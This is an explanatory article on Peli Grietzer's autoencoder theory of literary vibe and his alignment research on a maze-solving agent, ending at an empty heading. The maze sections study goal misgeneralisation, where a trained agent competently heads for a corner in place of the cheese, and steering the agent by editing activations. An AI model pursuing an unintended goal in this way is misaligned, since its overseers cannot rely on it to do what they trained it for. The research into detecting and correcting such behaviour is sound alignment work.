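# Peli Grietzer on literary mood, a maze-solving network and AI alignment

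## From literary theory to machine learning: the autoencoder as a model of a vibe

Peli Grietzer is a literary theorist and machine learning researcher. He built a theory, based on a type of neural network called the autoencoder, of what people mean when they say that a novel, a playlist or a rainy street has a certain "vibe". Since 2023 he has also worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

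Grietzer earned his doctorate in comparative literature at Harvard, in collaboration with the Einstein Institute of Mathematics in Jerusalem. On his website he says he worked with the literary scholars Stephanie Burt and William Flesch and the mathematician Tomer Schlank. His dissertation, *Ambient Meaning: Mood, Vibe, System* (2018), gives a mathematical reading of the old Romantic thesis that a work of literature can communicate an understanding of the real world too complex to put into words. He condensed the argument into twenty-two numbered paragraphs in "A Theory of Vibe", an essay published in the online journal Glass Bead in 2017.

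In 2023 he took part in SERI MATS 3.0, a training programme for alignment researchers, and joined a team there that studied a maze-solving network. In 2026 he published a long essay arguing that rational AIs should follow practices instead of goals.

### How an autoencoder works

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation for the input being processed. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* treat the list of a layer's activations as a representation of the input. A good network produces similar lists for two photographs of golden retrievers, even when their pixels differ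 greatly.

To train the network, a programmer chooses a measure of error, called the loss. The training procedure then runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights little by little to lower the loss, so nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. Grietzer (2017), in *Théorie de la « vibe »*, the French version of the essay, sets out the parts:

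1. The feature function takes an object, for instance an image file of a face, and puts out a short list of numbers, the features.
2. The decoder takes that list, and nothing else, and produces a new image file.
3. The difference between the original and the copy is the reconstruction error.

During training, an optimiser repeatedly compares the originals with their copies and slightly adjusts both functions. A friend of Grietzer's who blogs as The Liberated Mathematician writes in *Peli's Vibes part 2* (2017) that the optimiser stops when it has no further adjustments to make.

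There are far more possible images than possible short lists, so many images share a list, while each list decodes into only one image. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but an autoencoder can keep the loss small by using its few numbers for the patterns that run through the whole training set. Grietzer suggests thinking of each feature as a predicate with a dial beside it, running from 0 for "not at all" to 9 for "extremely". The decoder uses the same dials as instructions for how strongly to apply each of its techniques when building an image.

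An example with two coordinates and one feature shows the mechanism. The feature is the mean of the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs that mean twice. The point (3,5) becomes 4, which the decoder turns into (4,4). The error is the distance between the original and rebuilt points, which is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The point (4,4) also becomes 4, so the decoder rebuilds it without error.

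Grietzer uses "canon" to mean the set of all inputs that a trained autoencoder rebuilds without error. In this example, the canon is the diagonal line of points whose coordinates are equal. In a realistic case, every pixel of an image is a coordinate, there is more than one feature, and the canon is a curved surface in a space of thousands of dimensions (mathematicians call such a surface a manifold). The canon need not contain any of the training examples. It consists of the objects that this set of dials can express completely, so if training went well, it is a simplified, idealised version of the things the network trained on.

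The autoencoder was no longer new in 2017. In his first footnote, Grietzer calls the standard kind outdated and points to newer generative networks, but his theory depends only on the relation between a short code and the things that can be rebuilt from it.

### Individually complex, collectively simple

Grietzer describes the members of a canon, which need not look alike, as "individually complex but collectively simple". He explains the phrase with Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest description that specifies it completely in a given language. For example, a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the full list.

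He illustrates this with the 64k Intro, a genre from the hacker subculture known as the demoscene. A 64k Intro is a rich animated world that fits into 64 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the memory such a world would normally take. Programmers generate everything in it, from the architecture and camera movements to the surface textures, using a small set of patterns that recur at every scale. This lets a tiny program produce all the world's views, each of which looks intricate.

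Suppose that describing an object from scratch takes 400 bits. Suppose also that a schema, a compact language suited to objects of this kind, takes 1,000 bits to set out, after which each object takes only 50. Two objects take 800 bits from scratch and 1,100 with the schema. With three objects the schema becomes the shorter option, at 1,150 bits against 1,200, and with ten it takes 1,500 against 4,000. In an autoencoder, the decoder is the schema, and the canon is the set of objects the decoder can describe in few bits.

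In Grietzer's theory, a vibe is the unity of a set of things that one small vocabulary of features can generate. The vocabulary must be small because any collection fits some vocabulary, even if only one that lists its members by name, so fitting one is a real property of a collection only when the vocabulary is small.

Grietzer acknowledges in a footnote that he uses the term "Kolmogorov complexity" loosely. The standard definition requires a language that can describe any computation, and a decoder is not such a language. He drops this requirement and calls the relaxed measure "Kolmogorov+". The accounting above still works, because it needs only description lengths. But no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, even in its strict form, so the measure explains what collective simplicity is without providing a way to calculate it for a novel.

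### From the canon to Kafka

Grietzer moves to literature with two suppositions. The first is that a person who senses a vibe in some part of the world has grasped something comparable to the functions of an autoencoder trained on it. The second is that the imagined world of a literary work can be treated as a canon. Everything in Dante's *Inferno*, including its souls, demons and machines, fits Dante's hell. In *Waiting for Godot*, Vladimir and Estragon could say or do only a small range of things, and the play nearly exhausts that range. Such strict unity could then serve as an idealised model of a weaker unity in real life.

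Kafka is Grietzer's main example. Kafka's readers learn to notice something Kafkaesque in a trip to the bank, a break-up, a police interrogation, waking in a daze or getting lost in a foreign city. According to Grietzer, they learn this partly by discovering that Kafka's world, which is built throughout by its own rules, can produce surprisingly good likenesses of such experiences. The fiction approximates the trip to the bank in the way that (4,4) approximates (3,5).

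The existence of the word "Kafkaesque" is some evidence for the theory, since readers evidently take something general from the books. But the word could also exist because people remember two or three situations from *The Trial* and notice when others resemble them. Deciding between these explanations would require showing that Kafka's readers learn a whole system of distinctions, which they can also apply to cases unlike anything in the plots, and Grietzer reports no test of this.

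The theory offers a reason why a vibe resists paraphrase. One could in principle pass on what an autoencoder has learned by reciting its weights, but they would mean nothing to a listener. It is more practical to give the recipient examples from the canon to train on. If people grasp vibes in a similar form, they can share them only by building sets of idealised things, and such a set can be called a work of art. In *The Research Partner*, the critic Nora N. Khan quotes an interview in which Grietzer defined a vibe as an interdependent triplet of "a worldview, a method of mimesis, and canon of privileged objects". These correspond, in order, to the encoder, the round trip from input to copy, and the surface of perfectly rebuilt inputs.

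A schema also leaves things out, and Grietzer uses this to connect his theory to Sianne Ngai, a literary critic who argued in *Ugly Feelings* that the tone of a work can represent an ideology. The mean-of-two-coordinates network cannot represent the difference between 3 and 5, so everything it reconstructs has equal coordinates. One can describe the network by what it erases, which Grietzer associates with ideology, or by the common feel of what it renders best, which he associates with tone. Both descriptions pick out the same set of features, so a critic who wants to know what a novel makes unthinkable can start from its mood.

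A meaning that can't be separated from its expression resembles the Romantic symbol, and Grietzer discusses the resemblance at length. For Goethe and, a century later, Yeats, a single image reveals an idea beyond itself that no language could state. Grietzer finds a different relation in Modernists such as Gertrude Stein and William Carlos Williams, whose slogan was "no ideas but in things". A Modernist poem groups objects in an unfamiliar way, and the abstract idea is the affinity among them. He compares this with the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that a universal, such as redness, is nothing more than a natural class of things. A canon fits the Modernist picture better than the Romantic one, because no single member of it carries the vibe.

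### Does a canon determine its autoencoder?

Much of this depends on Grietzer's mathematical claim that a trained autoencoder and its canon are effectively equivalent, meaning that they are roughly equivalent in logic and each can be computed quickly from the other. He adds that training a new network on a small sample of the canon is enough to replicate the original network. If he is right, a reader who absorbs enough of Kafka's world acquires Kafka's way of seeing; otherwise, the reader could know that world perfectly and still see the bank differently from Kafka.

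Getting from the autoencoder to the canon is easier than the reverse, but even this needs a well-trained network. For example, if the encoder takes the mean of two coordinates and the decoder turns 4 into (4,5), 5 into (5,6) and so on, the point (4,5) comes back as (4.5,5.5). No input comes back unchanged, so the canon is empty.

The other direction fails without a further assumption, because two autoencoders can share a canon and still give different outputs for every point outside it. Suppose we replace the mean with a feature that keeps only the first coordinate, and leave the decoder unchanged. Every point on the diagonal still comes back as itself, so the canon is the same. But (3,5) now becomes 3 and returns as (3,3), where the mean gave (4,4).

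The missing assumption is that the autoencoder rebuilds each input as the *nearest* member of its canon. The nearest point to (3,5) on the diagonal is (4,4), so the assumption selects the mean and rules out the first coordinate. According to The Liberated Mathematician's summary, Grietzer's dissertation supplies this assumption: for inputs close enough to the canon, the round trip is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it moves each point perpendicularly onto the surface. The Liberated Mathematician presents the equivalence as following from the fact that the canon is a manifold, but that fact alone is not enough, since both toy networks have the same manifold.

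Training can favour a feature function that picks the nearest rebuild, but only if some of the examples lie off the canon. With the decoder held fixed, the total error is smallest when the feature function sends every training example to the code of its nearest rebuild. If (3,5) is among the examples, the first-coordinate network makes an error of 2 on it and the mean makes an error of 1.41, so training favours the mean. If all the examples lie on the canon, both networks have zero error and training favours neither. The formal definition in *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) has the same limit, because it requires the round trip to stay close to the identity only on the surface where the data lie.

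This is awkward for the literary argument, because a book gives its reader a sample from the canon, and real trips to the bank lie off the canon. Kafka's pages alone cannot determine how a reader should reconstruct such a trip, so something else has to favour the nearest match. In machine learning, a common method is to feed the network slightly corrupted copies and train it to recover the clean originals. On the diagonal, with equal and independent noise in both coordinates, the mean then has half the average squared error of the first coordinate, and training finds it. Human perception may well have a similar bias, and readers bring to Kafka a lifetime of experience with banks and break-ups. Either would repair the claim, but only by adding a premise about readers that the mathematics of the canon does not provide.

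*Manifolds* (2020), a friendly response to Grietzer on the blog Pseudopodium, points out that infinitely many surfaces can fit any finite set of points. Grietzer's insistence on a small vocabulary is the natural reply, since most of those surfaces would take far longer to describe than a straight line. This reply holds as long as teacher and learner agree on which descriptions are short.

Two networks that agree on every reconstruction can still differ in the distances between works. Grietzer maintains that grasping a style includes judging differences within it, such as how far apart two scenes in Kafka are by Kafka's standards. In an autoencoder, those differences are distances between feature lists. Suppose the feature is the cube of the mean instead of the mean, and the decoder takes the cube root before writing the number down twice. Every reconstruction stays the same, but in feature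 space (1,1) and (2,2) are now 7 apart and (2,2) and (3,3) are 19 apart, where both gaps used to be 1. Grietzer is right that a complete table of such distances would determine the feature function, up to shifts and reflections, which leave the distances unchanged. The canon alone does not contain that table, but it has its own geometry, given by distances along the surface, and the argument works if readers use those distances.

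### Critics of the theory

In *Is a vibe the same thing as a style?*, published in It's Her Factory, the philosopher Robin James accepts that machine learning systems perceive vibes but objects to Grietzer's using "vibe" and "style" interchangeably. James defines a style by its contents, such as the guitars, drums and verse-chorus structure of rock songs, and a vibe by how contents line up. An office corridor, a loading dock and a hotel atrium at night share almost no objects, but all three have a vibe people online call "liminal space", because nothing is happening in any of them and their objects make that noticeable. Streaming services likewise offer "chill" playlists of country, jazz and 1980s pop.

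The examples are good, but they count against the word "style" more than against the theory. Grietzer locates a canon's unity in a shared vocabulary of variation, not in shared contents. In his account of reading, the unity of style follows from the constant way in which things change. A corridor and a loading dock could both score high on a feature such as "emptied of activity". James's distinction does show that the theory needs a way to specify the relevant level of features. An autoencoder trained on songs' instruments and structures would learn genres, while one trained on the same songs' energy and density might learn "chill".

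Pseudopodium makes a related point about nostalgic music. A recording cannot show whether a song is nostalgic, because that depends on when and where the listener first heard it. An autoencoder can only organise the dimensions that somebody has chosen to record. The writer also doubts that any repeatable algorithm explains much about animal experience, and this doubt would apply to any computational theory of mood.

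A software engineer writing as Ludwig Yeetgenstein makes a harsher criticism. In *Nameless Feeling*, published in Real Life, he cites Grietzer for the parallel between vibes and neural networks and thinks it reflects badly on both. A network may detect that people carry umbrellas when it is cloudy but miss the rain that connects the two. In his view, people who settle for a vibe settle for the same kind of association and give up on interpretation, narrative and causes. He adds that vibes and neural networks both recycle what already exists and so lead culture into dead ends.

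The complaint about novelty is mainly about recommendation systems and film franchises. It does not apply to Grietzer's Modernists, whose work consists of grouping things in ways nobody had before. The complaint about causes is harder to answer. The toy feature captures that two coordinates tend to rise together, and it would be the same whether the first caused the second, the second caused the first, or something unrecorded caused both.

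### Restatements since 2023

Grietzer makes larger claims for the theory in later versions. In *Why Poetry Is a Variety of Mathematical Experience* (2023), an essay carried by RealClearBooks, he returns to the Romantic belief that art can express the otherwise inexpressible conditions of ordinary sense and experience. He proposes that a mathematical view of pattern and mind makes this belief literally true. The 2017 essay put more weight on how Modernist practice differs from the Romantic symbol.

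In December 2024 Grietzer spoke at 38C3, a large annual hacker congress in Germany. The abstract of his talk, *Feelings of Structure in Life, Art, and Neural Nets* (Grietzer, 2024), introduces the term "feelings of structure" for experiences of the inner logic of a situation as a tone, a vibe or a mood. The term reverses "structures of feeling", a phrase from the critic Raymond Williams. Grietzer repeats his central claim in plainer words, writing that a work of art has a dense vibe, which represents a looser vibe in the real world and teaches people to feel it. He also writes that a work's vibe can model the "causal-material structure of a lifeworld". But an autoencoder provides nothing that would justify the word "causal", as the umbrella example shows. A vibe might still track causes indirectly, when things vary together because they share a cause, but that would need a separate argument.

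An updated text, "Theory of a Vibe '25", followed. Grietzer presented it to a general audience in *NM 92*, an episode of the podcast New Models (2026). The hosts introduced vibes as things that "exist as empirical objects in mathematical space", a much stronger claim than the suppositions of 2017. Supporting it would require measurements that recover a canon from an actual body of work and show that readers of that work sort new experiences the way the recovered network does. Grietzer also publishes short essays in a free newsletter, Second Balcony, and is turning the research into a book for general readers.

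## Predicting when the maze agent goes for the cheese

Grietzer's first alignment project was about a mouse in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained neural networks to steer the mouse to a piece of cheese. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes those that led to reward more likely. This produces a policy network, which takes in what an agent observes and gives a probability for each possible action. Here the observation is a small colour image of the whole maze, and the actions are stepping in one of four directions or standing still. Reaching the cheese brought a reward of 10 and ended the run.

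The researchers trained fifteen versions of the agent. For version n, they placed the cheese at random within the top-right n by n squares of each maze. Grietzer's team focused on version 5, which has 3.5 million adjustable weights and was trained on 100,000 generated mazes until it reached the cheese almost every time. In tests the cheese could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes towards the top-right corner and sometimes to neither.

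Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, such as getting stuck or moving at random. In their formal definition, the agent earns little reward, but its movements are more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary rule.

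In version 1, the cheese was always in the corner square, so the network could earn every reward by going to the corner and did not need to respond to the cheese. In version 5, an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese by a few squares, so the network also had to learn something about cheese. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that corner-seeking survived in versions like this one, where it no longer earned full reward.

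### Shard theory and the advance predictions

Alex Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, wanted to test shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of learned influences on its decisions. Each influence, called a shard, is stronger in situations like those in which it was rewarded. During training, moves clearly aimed at the cheese rather than the corner nearly always happened when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. Shard theory therefore suggests that in new mazes the cheese's pull should increase gradually with its closeness to the mouse and with its closeness to the corner.

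Before publishing results, the team wrote down their predictions and invited readers to fill in a questionnaire. One reader gave a 70% probability that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter after controlling for other factors, and 90% that the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner would. Another leaned towards thinking the mouse would go for cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that. Both gave only a 10% probability that the network has a single objective that it plans towards.

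### From four features to three

The statistics concern the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split. Mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner have no decision square, so they can't be used to tell which of the two the agent favours. None of the mazes have loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares.

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues published a first analysis in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). A model using four features of each maze predicted with 83.3% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "yes". Three of the features affected the prediction as the team expected. The fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region, and the agent took the cheese more often when this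 distance was larger. The team had expected the opposite and admitted they were confused. A commenter, Dan Braun, warned that when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading.

Grietzer followed up on the warning in a post, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). He did the statistics and wrote the draft, and Turner ran additional checks. Grietzer recorded 10,000 runs, each in a different random maze, and kept the 5,239 that could show a real choice. The team's later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), says this excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese inside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining runs, so any useful model had to predict the outcome correctly more often than that.

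Ten of the eleven candidate features were distances between five pairs of landmarks, each measured both in a straight line and in steps along the maze's paths. One pair was the cheese and the decision square. The other four paired each of these with the top-right square and with the top-right 5 by 5 region. The eleventh feature was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

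Grietzer first ran a separate logistic regression for each feature. Logistic regression models the logarithm of an outcome's odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. This logarithm equals a constant, the intercept, plus each feature multiplied by a coefficient. He fitted each model to a random 80% of the runs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over 1,000 such splits.

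Six features beat the baseline. All six had negative coefficients, meaning that the agent got the cheese less often when the distance was larger. The other five features, including every distance from the decision square to the corner, scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. The table lists the six features with their coefficients from two of Grietzer's regressions, one using all six and one using only three of them.

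| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient among six | Coefficient among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right region, straight line | 77.5% | 0.282 | – |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to top-right region, path | 73.5% | −0.003 | – |
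| Cheese to top-right square, path | 73.2% | 1.142 | – |

(The paper prints 0.523 without its minus sign. This is evidently a slip, since its text counts the feature among those whose sign never changed.)

### Why correlated distances are a problem

If two features rise and fall together, few cases show the effect of one without the other. A regression can then give one too much weight and the other too little, or even the wrong sign, and still predict well. The variance inflation factor measures this risk for each feature. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's variation that the other features predict.

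The path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. That correlation alone gives a variance inflation factor of 1/(1 − 0.886²), or about 4.65, close to the reported factors of 4.64 and 4.66. The variance of each coefficient is more than four times what it would be with uncorrelated features, and statisticians often treat a factor of 4 as a warning level. The third feature, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, has a factor of only 1.05. When all six features are included, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner have factors of about 108.

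On the advice of a statistician friend, Grietzer looked for features whose regression coefficients kept the same sign and whose removal reduced accuracy. He ran the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits, and the team also tried 200 random subsets of the features. He was left with three features, and a model using only these was 82.4% accurate, compared with 84.1% for all six. According to the post, the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times across the subsets, while Mini and colleagues report that none of the three ever did. Grietzer describes the procedure as non-rigorous.

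Neither account gives the units of distance, but the coefficients make sense if each distance was rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept of 1.355 then means that in a maze with average distances, the odds of the agent getting the cheese are about 3.9 to 1, or a 79% chance. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the top-right square, with the other two distances fixed, multiplies the odds by about 0.25 and cuts the chance to 49%. The units can't be maze squares, because cheese outside the training region is at least five squares from the top-right square, and at −1.405 per square, with the same intercept, the agent would get it less than 1% of the time.

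### How secure are the three effects?

Grietzer next removed one feature at a time. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner, but only to 81.9% without the path distance to the cheese and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance to the cheese. Each test set held about 1,050 runs, so the last two drops amount to about five and seven runs.

Hand-edited mazes provide better evidence that the path distance matters. When the team lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to head for the cheese. They measured the probability of the agent's first step towards the cheese rather than its success rate, because the agent picks its actions partly at random and a longer path gives it more chances to go astray.

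Edits also show the effect of the corner. In one maze from the first post, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, while in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese that is closer to the mouse but farther from the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a student project on the same network, found a matching pattern inside it. Parts of a late layer indicate the way to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often the way to the corner when it is elsewhere.

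The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance to the cheese. Mazes that isolate it are hard to build, and the team's few attempts gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this feature did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer reports this as his biggest source of doubt, since his other findings had carried over to the new batch. The paper mentions only that its conclusions held on a second set of mazes, and its main text presents the effect more confidently than the post did.

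Mini and colleagues also ran the three-feature regression on versions 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for path distance and for the cheese's distance to the corner were negative in all thirteen. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in three versions, positive in one and negative in nine, though only barely negative in two of those nine. The regressions used a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, so a zero means the feature added little.

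These results are good evidence that the agent responds to the path length and to the cheese's position relative to the corner, but the evidence that it also responds to how close the cheese looks is much weaker.

### Shards or a utility function?

The straight-line effect matters because it would rule out one model of how the agent chooses. In this model, the agent assigns a fixed value C to the cheese and K to the corner, and discounts both by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step it has to take. With *a* steps to the cheese and *b* to the corner, it should choose the cheese whenever γᵃC is greater than γᵇK. Two mazes with the same step counts should therefore produce the same choice, even if the straight-line distance to the cheese differs.

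A network that processes images could easily break the rule. Its layers pass information between neighbouring patches of the picture, so cheese just behind a wall is close to the mouse in the computation even if the path to it is long. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began, and Grietzer thinks such effects favour describing the network in terms of shards, whose "voting power" depends on the context.

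One discarded feature, the length of the route from the cheese to the corner, complicates the case. Since the mazes have no loops, this route always passes through the decision square, and its length is *a* + *b*. When Grietzer added it to his three features, its coefficient was 1.099 and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. If *a* is fixed, a longer route means a larger *b*, so the agent took the cheese more often when the corner was a longer walk away, as a discounting agent would. Grietzer set the feature aside because its sign had flipped and he saw no intuitive mechanism behind it. But a sign can also flip because a real effect only shows up once the regression holds other features fixed. A reader of the first post had suggested a similar explanation, least effort, for the puzzling fourth feature in that post.

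Discounting can't be the whole explanation, because both straight-line distances kept their negative coefficients in that regression. The stronger of the two, from the cheese to the corner, is enough to count against an agent with two fixed-value goals. But Grietzer himself describes a utility function that could account for it:

- Every turn brings some value, which is higher the closer the agent is to the top-right corner.
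- Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant amount.
- The agent discounts the future, and its plans leave out the fact that reaching the cheese ends the run.

For such an agent, cheese near the corner is worth a detour because the detour loses little of the corner's value, while a long path to the cheese still counts against going. The function therefore accounts for the two well-supported effects. It gives no direct role to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, so the choice between this function and shards depends largely on the least secure of the three findings. Grietzer was "somewhat skeptical" that such a function would fit the data in detail, but he left the test for later.

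He also suspected that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be hard to describe with any fixed utility function. Statistics from the decision square can't show such a change because they record only one choice per maze. He asked which of the two descriptions better approximates the agent's behaviour, and didn't claim that either would be exact.

### Would a better learner simply find the cheese?

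In the comments on Grietzer's post, one reader argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. A stronger learner, the reader said, would become a pure cheese-finder, and a description in terms of goals and consequences would predict its behaviour better than one in terms of shards. Turner replied that the network was strong for its task, since a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. He added that shard agents can reason about consequences too, but he doubted that they search for the best way to achieve one objective that stays fixed across situations.

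The reader then suggested trying DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, and offered even odds that a medium or large version would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that and very surprised by more than 99%.

The same reader predicted that slightly more varied training, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner, would also be enough. Turner disagreed about most slight changes, pointing out that even version 15 sometimes goes to the corner. But he thought that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares of the maze had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

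Langosco and colleagues had already tested the effect of varying the training levels in another game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right and ignore coins placed elsewhere. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels largely fixed this.

A similar maze required more exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) usually put the cheese in the top-left corner and varied the share of training levels in which it was somewhere else. With standard training, the agent kept going to the wrong place until that share reached about 10%. The researchers also explain why rare exceptions may not help. If the best possible score is 1 and the cheese has moved in 1% of levels, ignoring the move lowers the average score by at most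 0.01, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on those levels more often. All the regret-based methods they tried worked in this maze when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best one worked even when only one level in 100,000 did, though it relied on a separate program that calculated the best achievable score for every maze.

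These results support the reader's claim about variety, provided there is enough variety or training seeks out the rare cases. They also support Turner's claim about slight changes under standard training. They don't settle the DreamerV3 wager, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO, the learning algorithm that trained the original maze agent.

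## Finding and editing the network's record of where the cheese is

The regressions describe the maze agent's choices but can't show how the network arrives at them. In early 2023 the same team also examined the network's activations and found that they could change where the mouse went by editing a few activations. They described this work in their first post, published that March, and added measurements in a paper in October.

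The network has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small patch of the previous grid, using the same weights at every position, so its output keeps the layout of the maze picture. The team focused on a point about halfway through the network, where the output is 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768 numbers. The game grid is 25 squares wide, so each activation lines up with an area about one and a half squares across.

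According to the credits in the post and the paper, Turner suggested the main edits, designed experiments and wrote the post. Ulisse Mini devised the plots that show the agent's preferred direction at every square, and built a maze editor. Grietzer did the statistics, found the most important channel and proposed an explanation for the first successful edit. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code for intercepting and changing activations. Mrinank Sharma wrote most of the paper, and Austin Meek ran further analyses for it.

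### Subtracting the cheese vector

The first edit used a steering vector, which is the difference between a network's activations in two runs. A researcher adds this vector to the activations in later runs, or subtracts it from them. Mini and colleagues explain it with an imaginary layer that has two activations. A picture of a maze with cheese produces (1,3), and the same maze without cheese produces (0,2), so the cheese vector is (1,3) − (0,2) = (1,1). If the mouse later reaches a square where the activations would be (0,0), subtracting the vector gives (−1,−1), and the network computes its next action from those numbers.

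At the starting square the result is trivial, because the subtraction turns (1,3) back into (0,2), as if someone had removed the cheese. But the team computed the vector only once for each maze, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. At other squares, the subtraction is not guaranteed to have the same effect as removing the cheese.

It mostly did. In 100 mazes, the median probability that the agent would step towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector had a more specific effect than general damage to the network.

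The team first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese. Adding it should then have made the agent seek cheese more, but it did almost nothing. A vector from one maze also usually had no effect in another.

Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular place in the picture. Adding it would then signal cheese where the network already detects it, which would explain why adding it has no effect. His hypothesis also predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place. The team tried this with two mazes that had different walls, and it worked. Vectors often transferred even when the cheese positions differed by up to two squares in each direction.

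A stricter test compares the edited network with an unedited one that receives a picture without cheese. The agent behaved the same way in both cases in two of the mazes shown in the paper, but not in a third. Mini and colleagues report a few such mismatches, so they treat local blindness as an important approximation and not the whole explanation. They compared plots of individual mazes by eye and didn't count how often the behavior matched.

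In a follow-up post, Turner found that the cheese vector also worked on the other versions of the agent that go out of their way for cheese, although version 2 does this so rarely that its result was ambiguous.

Turner also made a "top-right vector", based on Grietzer's observation that the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has a path reaching closer to the corner of the picture. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding the resulting vector often drew the agent to the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects together. Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did not make the agent avoid the corner. Turner had no explanation for this, and Grietzer's hypothesis about blindness to cheese doesn't explain it either.

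### Channel 55 and the resampling test

The cheese vector changes activations throughout the layer. Grietzer looked through the affected channels and found that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was, typically around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, around −0.2. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the agent became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese, and he saw no other effect. He and Turner then checked all 128 channels and found ten more whose pattern moved with the cheese.

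In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected an intermediate layer of a maze network from the same family and saw no channel that responded only to the cheese. They suggested that deeper layers might be needed to identify it.

A pattern that follows the cheese might still have little influence on the agent, or might carry other information as well. The team tested the hypothesis that the eleven channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location. Their test is a form of causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022:

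1. Run the network on a maze, A, and record the probability of each action.
2. Generate another maze, B, with different walls but with the cheese in the same place. Run the network on B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A again, but replace those eleven channels with the values saved from B before the run continues.
4. Compare the resulting action probabilities with the original ones.
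5. Repeat the procedure with a maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the hypothesis is exactly right, values from B, which has the cheese in the same place, should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, but also something else that affects decisions.

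A second measurement was less favourable. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Most of the change for the cheese-tracking channels remained even when the cheese stayed where it was. It was also larger than the change for the other channels, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. Turner thought these results were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The team suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence of every kind. They also warned that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

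That warning is serious because the mazes have no loops, so the first step towards the cheese differs from the first step towards the corner only at squares on the route between the two. An average over all squares therefore gives little weight to the places where the cheese's location matters, and small disturbances elsewhere can outweigh the effect. A commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the agent would visit it. The decision-square figures already avoid much of the problem and are the better evidence.

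### Retargeting the mouse

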